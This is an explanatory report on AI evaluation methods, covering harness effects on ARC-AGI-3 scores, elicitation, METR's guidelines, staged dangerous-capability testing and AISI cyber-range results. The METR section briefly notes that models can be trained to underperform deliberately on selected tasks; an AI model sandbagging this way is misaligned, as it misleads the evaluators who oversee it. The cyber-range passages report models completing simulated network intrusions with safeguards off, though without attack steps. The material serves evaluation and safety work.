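ARC Prize tested the next model, GPT-6 Astra, in both ways. Its *standard harness* gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The *provider adapter* uses the memory features that the model's developer designed for it. These are the semi-private scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

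| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

GPT-6 Astra did better at the lowest effort setting with the adapter than at the highest without it. More reasoning on each turn didn't make up for losing information from earlier turns. The run at maximum effort cost $17,332 with the adapter and $26,098 without it, so the adapter didn't help simply by increasing spending.

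An evaluator who tried the model only at low effort on the standard harness would have scored it at 17.5%, and could reasonably have left most of these games out of later tests. She would then have missed that, at maximum effort with the adapter, the model needed fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels.

### Equal conditions and suitable conditions

By November, several models had scores from both set-ups. The standard scores of the last three models below come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. ARC Prize's results list doesn't include the set-up for Claude Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but that score presumably comes from the adapter because it is well above the model's standard score.

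| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

Fable 5.2 is well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra in the standard column and slightly behind it in the other. Both rankings are valid. ARC Prize argues that one set-up measures how models compare under a shared interface, while the other measures how well a model does with the features its developer built for it.

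There is a good case for the standard harness. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the technical report that introduced the test, argues that an official score should reflect the model's general intelligence, not the human intelligence that went into a system designed for these games. It adds that a truly general AI shouldn't need outside help tailored to the task. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize said in reply to OpenAI's higher score that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair.

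The standard harness is also still informative. The standard score rose by 7.6 points from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, while the adapted score could rise by only 0.1 points. The adapter had made nearly every game too easy to separate the two models.

But giving every model the same interface doesn't handicap them all equally. Gemini 4 Argon lost almost three times as many points as Fable 5.2 when both had to rely on their own notes. Some of that difference may reflect real ability, since deciding what to write down is a useful skill, and some may come from how each developer trained its model to remember things. OpenAI trains its models on conversations that keep their earlier reasoning, so a harness that removes that reasoning puts them in an unfamiliar situation.

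The way a harness presents a game may also suit some models better than others. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) points out that a harness can show the games as images, grids of symbols, summaries of the objects or lists of what just changed, and that the benchmark doesn't specify which to use.

Publishing both scores seems right, and it has been ARC Prize's policy since September. But comparing one model's adapted score with another's standard score can mislead. ARC Prize's results list shows GPT-5.6 at 7.8% and GPT-6 at 99.95%, a rise of 92 points in two months. The rise on the standard harness was still enormous, at 55 points, but the other 37 came from the change of set-up. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* makes a similar complaint about the publicity for GPT-6, which featured the 99.9% although ARC Prize had published both figures on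 launch day.

### Training every model before the test

Changing prompts or memory settings leaves the model itself unchanged, but an evaluator can also train each model on the kind of task in the test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, propose this to make comparisons fairer. Developers use different and often secret training data, so a model may outscore an otherwise better one because it has already been trained on similar questions. Giving every model the same training on the task should remove most of that advantage.

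The researchers took 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters and trained a separate copy of each for each of 24 benchmarks, making 1,464 trained models. Each copy went through up to 50,000 training examples five times. They tried three learning rates, kept the version that did best on a separate set of validation questions, and scored it on the test questions. The training and test questions were different but came from the same benchmark.

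To see whether two benchmarks rank the models alike, they used *Kendall's tau*:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

If there are no ties, two benchmarks rank a share (1 + τ)/2 of model pairs in the same order. Without the training, τ averaged 0.52, so two benchmarks disagreed on the order of 24% of model pairs on average. With it, τ averaged 0.76, and they disagreed on 12%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For the two mathematics tests, τ rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

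Training changed some models' ranks considerably. On one question-answering test, Qwen1.5-14B ranked 50th of the 61 models before training, just behind a GPT-2 model with 335 million parameters, and 14th after it. An evaluator who used the untrained result to decide which questions were too hard for Qwen1.5-14B would have been wrong about some of them.

Zhang and colleagues call a model's score after training its *potential*, as opposed to its present performance. They found that a single underlying factor accounted for 86% of the variation in potential across models and benchmarks. For models without earlier instruction training, *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, predicted how well a model did after the training, even when measured beforehand. That makes it less likely that the training simply created the agreement.

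The choice of benchmarks may still make the improvement look somewhat larger than it is. Zhang and colleagues started with 37 benchmarks that had enough training data, and dropped six because of oddities such as more than a fifth of the models failing to improve with training. They left out seven others because they take a lot of computing time and are too hard for small models. The result therefore applies to benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice, that were chosen partly because this kind of training works on them.

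Potential is the right thing to measure for a company that plans to train a model for its own purposes. A customer who will use the model as it is needs the ordinary score, as Zhang and colleagues also recommend. If a model has a low present score on a task but high potential, an evaluator has reason to be cautious about leaving that task out, because the next version may have had the training that this one lacked.

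Training can also give a model an ability it didn't have before. Fifty thousand examples are enough to teach it quite a lot. After such training, an evaluator can't easily tell whether the model already had the ability and only needed to learn the question format.

### Brought out or supplied

The same doubt applies to prompts and tools. A correct response is no evidence of what the model can do if the prompt contains the answer, but it is the model's own work if the prompt is only "think carefully". Most elicitation falls between these extremes.

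*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the Schema harness, which has the model write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against what happens and then plan with it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games this way. Within one month, the same model had scored 13%, 38% and 95% on the same 25 games. The Schema result is a hard case because the model found the rules and wrote the programs, but people gave it the method.

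One way to judge such a result is to test the set-up on *held-out tasks*, which its designers have never seen. Designers who have studied the tasks may build in hints without meaning to. *ARC-AGI-3* calls this task-specific overfitting, which is why ARC Prize keeps scores from public games off its official leaderboard.

A lower score on held-out tasks doesn't prove that the designers built in hints, because those tasks may be harder. The evaluator should compare the drop with the drop under a plain set-up:

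overfitting = (drop with the help) − (drop without it)

Without help, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, a drop of 5.5 points. If it scored 95% and 60% with a special harness, about 30 of the 35 lost points would be suspicious. This is a rough guide, because a 5-point drop from a score near zero is proportionally far larger than one from a score near 95%.

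Testing on held-out games can't detect help that works for every game of this kind. A harness might include a description of how such games usually go, and the model would then do equally well on unseen games. *ARC-AGI-3* calls this domain-specific overfitting. The evaluator needs different tasks that use the same ability to detect it, such as learning unfamiliar software without a manual.

She can also *give the same help to a weaker model*. In an invented example, help raises a new model's score from 20 to 70 tasks out of 100, and an old model solves 10 without help. If the help raises the old model's score to 62, nearly all of the new model's gain probably came from the help. If it raises the old model's only to 14, the new model is adding something the old one lacks.

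OpenAI's two settings look like the second case. With retained reasoning and compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 38.3% on the easier public games, and GPT-6 Astra reached 98.6% on the semi-private ones at the same reasoning effort. The software wasn't identical, but memory alone clearly isn't enough to win these games. The memory also contains only what the model worked out about them, so it is fair to say the adapter brought out an ability Astra already had.

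A weaker model's failure to benefit is harder to interpret, as *Continual-ARC* (2026) shows. The researchers gave a small Qwen model a harness for storing programs and notes while it worked through a stream of puzzles. Without training, Qwen did worse because of the extra tools, solving 18 of 100 held-out puzzles in this harness but 31 in a simple loop with no memory.

In another version, a different model, GLM, played the whole stream with expert guidance and wrote all the programs and notes, solving 98% of the puzzles. Qwen, a weaker model, gained nothing measurable from GLM's notes on the held-out puzzles, even though the notes contained a great deal of supplied knowledge and the puzzles used the same basic building blocks. If a weaker model improves as much as a stronger one, the improvement comes from the help, but help that doesn't improve the weaker model may still contain a lot that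 only a stronger model can use.

After training, Qwen solved 47 to 52 of the held-out puzzles, compared with 22 to 33 when it had expert guidance but no training. *Continual-ARC* concludes that the training taught Qwen something about the puzzles themselves as well as how to operate the harness. Qwen now has this ability, but the training supplied it.

### A fixed budget of set-ups

A set-up can get the best score by luck, just as a predictor or a task type can. The evaluator should therefore decide in advance how many set-ups to try, use the same number for every model, and report that number. She can then correct the scores for the number tried, or choose the set-up on one group of tasks and score it on another.

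Even a small amount of choice can matter. Zeng and colleagues first ran every game with one model or setting. If a game scored below 80, they ran it again with another and kept the higher score. Suppose a model scores either 60 or 90 on a game, with equal chances, and the second run is no better than the first. Its true average is 75. Under this rule, it keeps a 90 from the first run half the time and otherwise gets a second try, so the expected score is

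½ × 90 + ½ × (½ × 90 + ½ × 60) = 82.5

The rule adds 7.5 points without any change in ability. That is too little to explain a rise from 13% to 95%, but it could easily change which of two good harnesses looks better. The rule calls for a second run only after a low score, so luck can raise the result but never lower it.

The budget should also cover computing time. Some systems rewrite their own harness between attempts, and their scores may rise only because they get more attempts. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) separates the effect of rewriting from the effect of extra attempts by comparing these systems with versions that make repeated attempts with a fixed harness. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, rewriting the harness still clearly helped.

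A long search can still be appropriate. If the question is whether a model could do something dangerous for a determined user, the best result from a hundred set-ups may be the relevant one, because that user could also try a hundred.

### Deciding which failures count

Evaluators have to decide when to stop improving a set-up and accept that the model can't do the task. METR, an evaluation group formerly called ARC Evals and unrelated to ARC Prize, published guidelines for this in 2024. Under these guidelines, evaluators improve the set-up on a development set of tasks, then score the model on a separate test set. The goal is to estimate what the model could do after a plausible amount of further work, since users or people who steal the model may do that work later.

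The guidelines classify failures by how easy they are to fix. A *spurious* failure, such as a bug that cuts off the instructions or a model refusing to try, has a simple fix that would work on almost any task. A *real* failure, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea, has no obvious fix. A *tradeoff*, such as a model checking its work so carefully that it runs out of time, has an easy fix that would cause problems elsewhere.

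The evaluator fixes spurious failures even when they first appear in the final test. She does her best to fix real failures on the development tasks, but doesn't fix any that still occur in the final test. She may either fix or leave failures that involve tradeoffs.

METR lets an evaluator repair a spurious failure and rerun the task, or count it as a success. In a hypothetical test of 100 tasks, a model solves 60, fails 24 for real reasons and fails 16 for spurious ones. Counting all 16 as successes gives a score of 76. If the evaluator repairs and reruns them, and the model does as well as it did on the other 84, it will solve about 11 more, for a score of 71. Rerunning is more accurate, but counting them all as successes takes less work and tends to overestimate the model.

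METR mainly worries about underestimating a model's ability. It advises that decisions to exclude or rerun attempts shouldn't lower the total score, and treats a much lower score after such decisions as evidence that someone is gaming the test. Developers can also train a model to underperform on selected tasks while it keeps most of its underlying ability, which is another reason for evaluators to actively try to bring that ability out. A company that wants to advertise its model has an incentive to overstate its ability, so its readers should worry more about unchecked successes. Under the guidelines, evaluators should look for memorised answers, but collect specific evidence before excluding a high score.

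It can be hard to tell a spurious failure from a real one. METR's examples of real failures include trouble using earlier information and trouble fitting a long task's history into the model's limited memory. GPT-5.6 Sol had this kind of trouble on ARC-AGI-3, and two existing settings removed much of it. METR partly allows for this by saying that real failures can come from poor tools as well as from the model. It also calls its advice "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses", because it had not yet run a full evaluation this way.

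The guidelines include two checks on the evaluator's work. She should run the whole procedure on a well-understood model and see whether the score is reasonable. She should also state that she knows of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and ideally a second team should then try to do so. GPT-5.6 Sol's official results would have failed the second check in July 2026, when OpenAI nearly tripled the model's score on the public games and Zeng and colleagues raised it sevenfold.

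## Testing a sample of the left-out tasks and reporting the result

An evaluator who leaves tasks out of a score can still test them, either by running them once a model passes an easier test or by running a random sample of them every time. Waiting saves money while models are weak, but it is safe only if a model that fails the easier test would also fail the harder tasks, an assumption that random sampling doesn't need.

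### Easy tests before hard ones

In *staged testing*, an evaluator runs a harder or more expensive test only on models that pass an easier one. Suppose the easy test costs $100 per model, the hard one costs $10,000, and one model in five passes the easy one. Testing in stages then costs an average of $100 + 0.2 × $10,000 = $2,100 per model, about a fifth of the cost of giving every model the hard test.

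Staging is especially attractive for tests of dangerous capabilities, such as carrying out a cyberattack. A weak model scores close to zero on a realistic attack, so evaluators learn more about it from an easier test.

The usual defence of staging is that the developer only needs to know that a weak model isn't dangerous at hacking yet, not exactly how good it is. On this view, a weak test is enough as long as full testing starts before any model reaches the danger threshold.

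Suppose models pass the easy test at ability *E* and become dangerous at ability *D*, and ability grows by at most *G* between one round of testing and the next. A model that failed the last round was below *E*, so it will be below *E* + *G* at the next one. The defence works if

*E* + *G* < *D*

The gap between *E* and *D* is called the *safety buffer*, and it has to be larger than the growth between tests. In 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to repeat its early-warning tests at every sixfold increase in *effective compute*, which is training compute adjusted for better methods, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. A model might pass the easy test at 100 units of effective compute and become dangerous at 500. If the developer tests at 90 units and then at 540, the model fails the easy test at 90 and is already dangerous at 540. If the developer tested at every doubling instead,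 the model would pass the easy test at 180, before it became dangerous.

### What failing the easy test has to mean

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute explain that using an easier test to rule out a dangerous ability assumes that a model must be able to pass the test to do the dangerous task. If the model can do harm by a route that doesn't need the tested skill, its failure on the test is falsely reassuring.

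They think evaluators could perhaps justify the assumption for misuse by people, if they understood the possible attacks as well as the attackers do. They see no way to justify it for AI systems acting on their own, which might succeed in ways no human would try.

Their companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), describes how the buffer can fail. The tests may be too far apart, as in the example above. The same improvement in training may produce the early ability and the dangerous one together. Someone may also find a better way to use the model, which can raise both abilities at once.

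In a cybersecurity example from Barnett and Thiergart, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one type in a benchmark. With a better harness from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it had several. If an evaluator had required 50% before moving on to harder tests, she would have stopped after the first result. If better elicitation could add up to *H* to the measured ability, the condition becomes *E* + *G* + *H* < *D*.

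A model can also fail the easy test by bad luck. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests leading models on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model has to break into. AISI reports that a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed one range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. A model with a 30% chance of success on each attempt fails three in a row 34% of the time, so an evaluator who allowed only three attempts would often have excluded it. Allowing ten attempts would reduce that risk to 3%.

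Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can show what a model can do but can't establish an upper limit on its abilities. They are right, so staging can never prove that a model is safe. An evaluator can still check how well her easy test has worked so far by giving the hard test to some of the models that failed the easy one. If any of them pass, the easy test is a poor filter.

### Stopping after several wrong answers

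Examiners use a similar rule in many human intelligence tests. The questions get harder as the test goes on, and the examiner stops after a fixed number of wrong answers in a row. She usually scores the questions she didn't ask as wrong. Stopping early saves time and spares a child a long series of questions that are too hard.

It can also lower the child's score. Suppose she has a 60% chance of answering each of ten questions correctly, and the examiner stops after three wrong answers in a row. The rule ends the test early 28% of the time, and her expected score falls from 6 to about 5.3. The loss is usually smaller on a real test, because the later questions are harder and she would have got fewer of them right.

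The examiner can avoid most of this by using item response theory to estimate the child's ability from the questions she asked, instead of counting the others as wrong. Her decision to stop depends only on answers she has already seen, so stopping doesn't undermine the estimate as long as the theory's formula describes the child well.

That is a bigger assumption for an AI model, because the tasks that are hard for people aren't always the ones that are hard for models. Suppose a model is given 20 tasks in order of difficulty for people. It solves the first eight, fails the next three, solves the five after that and fails the last four. It solves 13 in total, but an evaluator who stops after three failures records 8. Item response theory wouldn't help her much, because she couldn't tell from the first 11 results that the model would solve more tasks.

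AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a tool that ends a set of AI test runs when the estimated success rate is precise enough or has stopped changing, whether the model is doing well or badly. The tool presents the tasks in random order, so the hardest ones are as likely to come early as any others.

Pilditch's *Knowing When to Stop* reports that stopping early removed 57% to 97% of the planned runs in a test with 200 tasks and ten runs of each. AISI found that the scores barely changed. But removing 97% leaves 60 of the 2,000 runs, so at least 140 of the 200 tasks never ran. That is fine for estimating an average, but the skipped tasks could easily include a rare success. The tool therefore requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%. It also records each decision to stop and the reason, so people can check what was skipped.

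### The network that GPT-5.6 Sol never beat

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI said it couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system, because its test networks had no active defenders and few defensive tools. It decided to build harder ones.

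The hardest so far is Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. It has stronger security, and AISI didn't deliberately plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports 12 successes out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra, whose twelfth run ended early because of an unrelated technical fault.

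This difference is too large to be luck. Twelve successes out of 12 imply a true success rate of at least 78%, with 95% confidence. If GPT-5.6 Sol also had 12 attempts, its true rate could be at most 22%. An evaluator who used GPT-5.6 Sol as her reference model and dropped every task it failed would have dropped Zero Energy and missed this ability.

The conditions favoured the models in several ways:

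- AISI switched off the safeguards that normally limit help with hacking, so the results don't describe the public versions.
- The network had automated protection, but no security team was watching or responding.
- A configuration error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended.
- The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users.

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that better software around the model, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the results. AISI also thinks that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more text or different prompts. The model's failure is therefore a result for one set-up, as are the low scores on ARC-AGI-3.

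The models had differed much less on easier tests. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, reports results on short individual challenges. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on simulated network attacks and 85% on finding and exploiting flaws, while GPT-6 Astra got 100% on both. An evaluator who used these challenges as the easy stage would rightly have sent both models on to the hard one, but she couldn't have predicted from the scores that one model would always fail Zero Energy and the other would always succeed.

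On long tasks, a small difference in a model's success rate per step can greatly change its chance of finishing. The Last Ones has 32 steps. If a model had a 94% chance of completing each step and one failure ended the attack, its chance of finishing would be 0.94³², or 14%. At 99% per step, the chance would be 72%. Real models can retry a failed step, so this is only a rough estimate, but it suggests that a model that does well on the parts may need only a small improvement to complete the whole attack.

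Irregular also concluded that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, which seems to conflict with AISI's result. However, the two used different targets, and AISI's configuration error made its network easier to attack. Both models evaded detection only about half the time in Irregular's tests, and Zero Energy was a weak test of evasion because it had no security team.

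AISI's experience shows that in staged testing, the harder test must be ready when a model passes the easier one. AISI's Zero Energy test took five months to design, build and secure. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, quotes AISI's chief executive as saying they had expected it "to hold for a lot longer". If the next test takes five months to build, the buffer has to cover five months of progress, unless developers are willing to wait.

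A developer can also take precautions before the tests are conclusive. While GPT-6 Astra was still in development, OpenAI announced that preliminary results were too strong to rule out OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model can reach that level by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. OODA Loop reports that OpenAI later decided the model met the threshold and said this required stronger safeguards during development. Acting when tests can't rule out danger is safer than waiting for a model to pass the hardest test, because a late or badly designed test then delays the model rather than the safeguards.

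### Sampling the left-out tasks

An evaluator can test a random sample of the dropped tasks instead of running them all. She shouldn't pick the ones that look most promising, because the result would then apply only to promising tasks.

Suppose the model fails every task in the sample. If its true success rate on the dropped tasks is *r*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible:

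*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a model fails all 20 tasks in a random sample of the dropped tasks, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its success rate across the dropped tasks is about 14%. An evaluator would need to sample 59 tasks, again with no successes, to get the bound below 5%. If the dropped tasks are 40% of the pool, multiplying the bound by 0.4 gives the most that they could plausibly add to the pool score.

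| Tasks sampled, all failed | Highest plausible success rate | Most they could add to the pool score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 10 points |
| 20 | 14% | 6 points |
| 59 | just under 5% | 2 points |
| 299 | just under 1% | 0.4 points |

These figures apply to a large pool. The 200-task example has only 80 dropped tasks, so a sample of 20 covers a quarter of them. If the model fails all 20, it can plausibly solve at most 9 of the 80, or 11%. Lowering that limit below 5% would take a sample of 42 tasks, rather than the 59 needed for a large pool.

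A random sample can still miss a narrow ability. If the new model could solve just four of the 80 dropped tasks, a sample of 20 would contain none of them 31% of the time. If those four were all of one type, such as the only tasks involving images, she could avoid this by sampling each type separately, but she would learn only a little about each type.

Broken tasks, like those in SWE-bench Verified, also weaken the bound. If 10 of the 20 sampled tasks are impossible, only the other 10 failures are informative, and the highest plausible success rate on sound tasks rises from 14% to 26%. Checking 20 tasks by hand is much less work than checking 80. The evaluator should check them before she sees the new model's results, so that those results don't influence which tasks she counts as broken.

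### Putting the two parts together

In the example, the new model scores 95% on the 120 kept tasks. Suppose the evaluator also runs 20 of the 80 dropped tasks and the model solves 10. She weights each part by its share of the pool:

0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50% = 77%

This matches the true score because the sample happened to have the same success rate as all 80 dropped tasks. Usually the estimate would be somewhat off, with a typical error of about 10 points for the dropped tasks and, after multiplying by 0.4, about 4 points for the whole pool. Her 95% range is therefore roughly 69% to 85%, much narrower than the 57% to 97% she had from the kept tasks alone. The whole range is above the old model's 60%, which is enough to show that the new model is better.

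The model solved 124 of the 140 tasks she ran, or 89%, but this is 12 points too high for the full set because she ran every kept task and only a quarter of the dropped ones. To correct for this, she has to count each dropped task she ran as four.

If she also has predictions for individual tasks, she can use the augmented inverse propensity estimator, which works here because every dropped task had a chance of being sampled.

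### Dividing the budget

Running all the kept tasks may be a poor use of money if the model solves nearly all of them. To estimate the pool score as precisely as possible, the number of runs in each part should be proportional to

(share of the pool) × √(*p*(1 − *p*)) / √(cost per run)

where *p* is the model's success rate in that part. This is *Neyman allocation*, a standard result in survey sampling. It puts more runs where the results vary more. The kept part gets 0.6 × 0.22 = 0.13 and the dropped part gets 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, so if runs cost the same, about 60% of them should go to the dropped tasks.

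With 60 runs in total, the typical error in the pool score is:

| Runs on kept tasks | Runs on dropped tasks | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 54 | 6 | 8.0 points |
| 36 | 24 | 3.9 points |
| 24 | 36 | 3.5 points |

The exact split of runs matters little, but giving the dropped tasks almost no runs more than doubles the error. The evaluator doesn't know the success rates in advance, so she can start with ten runs in each part and use those results to decide how to split the remaining runs.

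Hard tasks usually cost more to run. If each dropped task costs four times as much as a kept one, the formula gives the dropped tasks 43% of the runs, and those runs still use three quarters of the money. She should spend even more on them if she mainly wants to find new abilities. If she only wants to check that an update hasn't broken anything, most of the runs should go to the kept tasks.

She also has to decide how much computing to allow for each attempt. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that higher limits change both the measured ability and the difficulty of the tasks that models can solve. Developers measure this computing in *tokens*, the pieces of text a model reads and writes. The Decoder, reporting on the same research, says a model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a human expert a minute, millions on an hour-long task, and billions on a week-long task.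 A single limit for every task therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and many of those will be among the left-out tasks.

On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. With a limit of 70 million, at least half of its successes would have counted as failures. It seems better to run 20 dropped tasks with enough tokens than 60 with too few, because failures at a low limit are mostly evidence about the limit. But more tokens don't always help. On a medical test, all the models' scores levelled off within the standard budget. AISI found that extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

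### When to redraw the subset

A subset becomes outdated as models improve, so the evaluator can decide in advance when to replace it. For example, she could choose a new subset whenever a model solves at least three of 20 randomly drawn dropped tasks. If the model's true success rate on the dropped tasks is 5%, it will solve at least three by luck 8% of the time. If the rate is 20%, it will do so 79% of the time, and if the rate is 50%, it is almost certain to.

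She shouldn't wait for a model with a new name before she samples again. The first model to complete Cooling Tower was a newer version of Mythos Preview, with the same name as the version AISI had tested earlier. Better prompts, new tools or a higher token limit are also good reasons to sample again. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the American policy institute CSIS, recommends that government agencies buying leading AI systems require regular tests and a new assessment after any material change in performance.

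Each check needs a fresh sample, since developers may have trained on tasks they have already seen. When the evaluator redraws the subset, she should choose the tasks using one set of runs and score them using another, for the same reason as in the coin-flip example. Running the same model once on both the old and new subsets also helps, because otherwise nobody can tell how much of the next change in the score comes from the new tasks rather than the model.

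### What to report

A reader can interpret a restricted score only if the evaluator states how she restricted it. In the example, she could report this:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Subset rule | Tasks that the old model solved |
| Data behind the rule | One run of the old model on all 200 tasks, none of it used in the new model's score |
| Coverage | 120 of 200 tasks, or 60% |
| Result outside the subset | 10 of 20 randomly drawn tasks solved, for an estimated pool score of 77% (95% range 69–85%) |
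| Set-ups tried | One prompt with standard tools, one attempt per task, the same token limit throughout |

An evaluator who tests in stages should list the tests she skipped and the result that led her to skip them. She should mark each one "not run", because readers would take a zero to mean that the model had failed and a blank to mean that there was nothing to test. Barnett and Thiergart go further. They would require developers to publish the assumptions behind their tests and justify them to outside experts, and would have development halted if the assumptions for a high-risk system didn't hold up.

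Some details of dangerous-capability tests have to stay private. CSIS suggests disclosing enough about methods and limitations for auditors to check the work, but no instructions that would help someone misuse a model. All five items in the table can be reported without such instructions. For example, an evaluator can report that a model failed all 20 randomly drawn hacking tasks, and that its true success rate could still be 14%, without describing any of the tasks.
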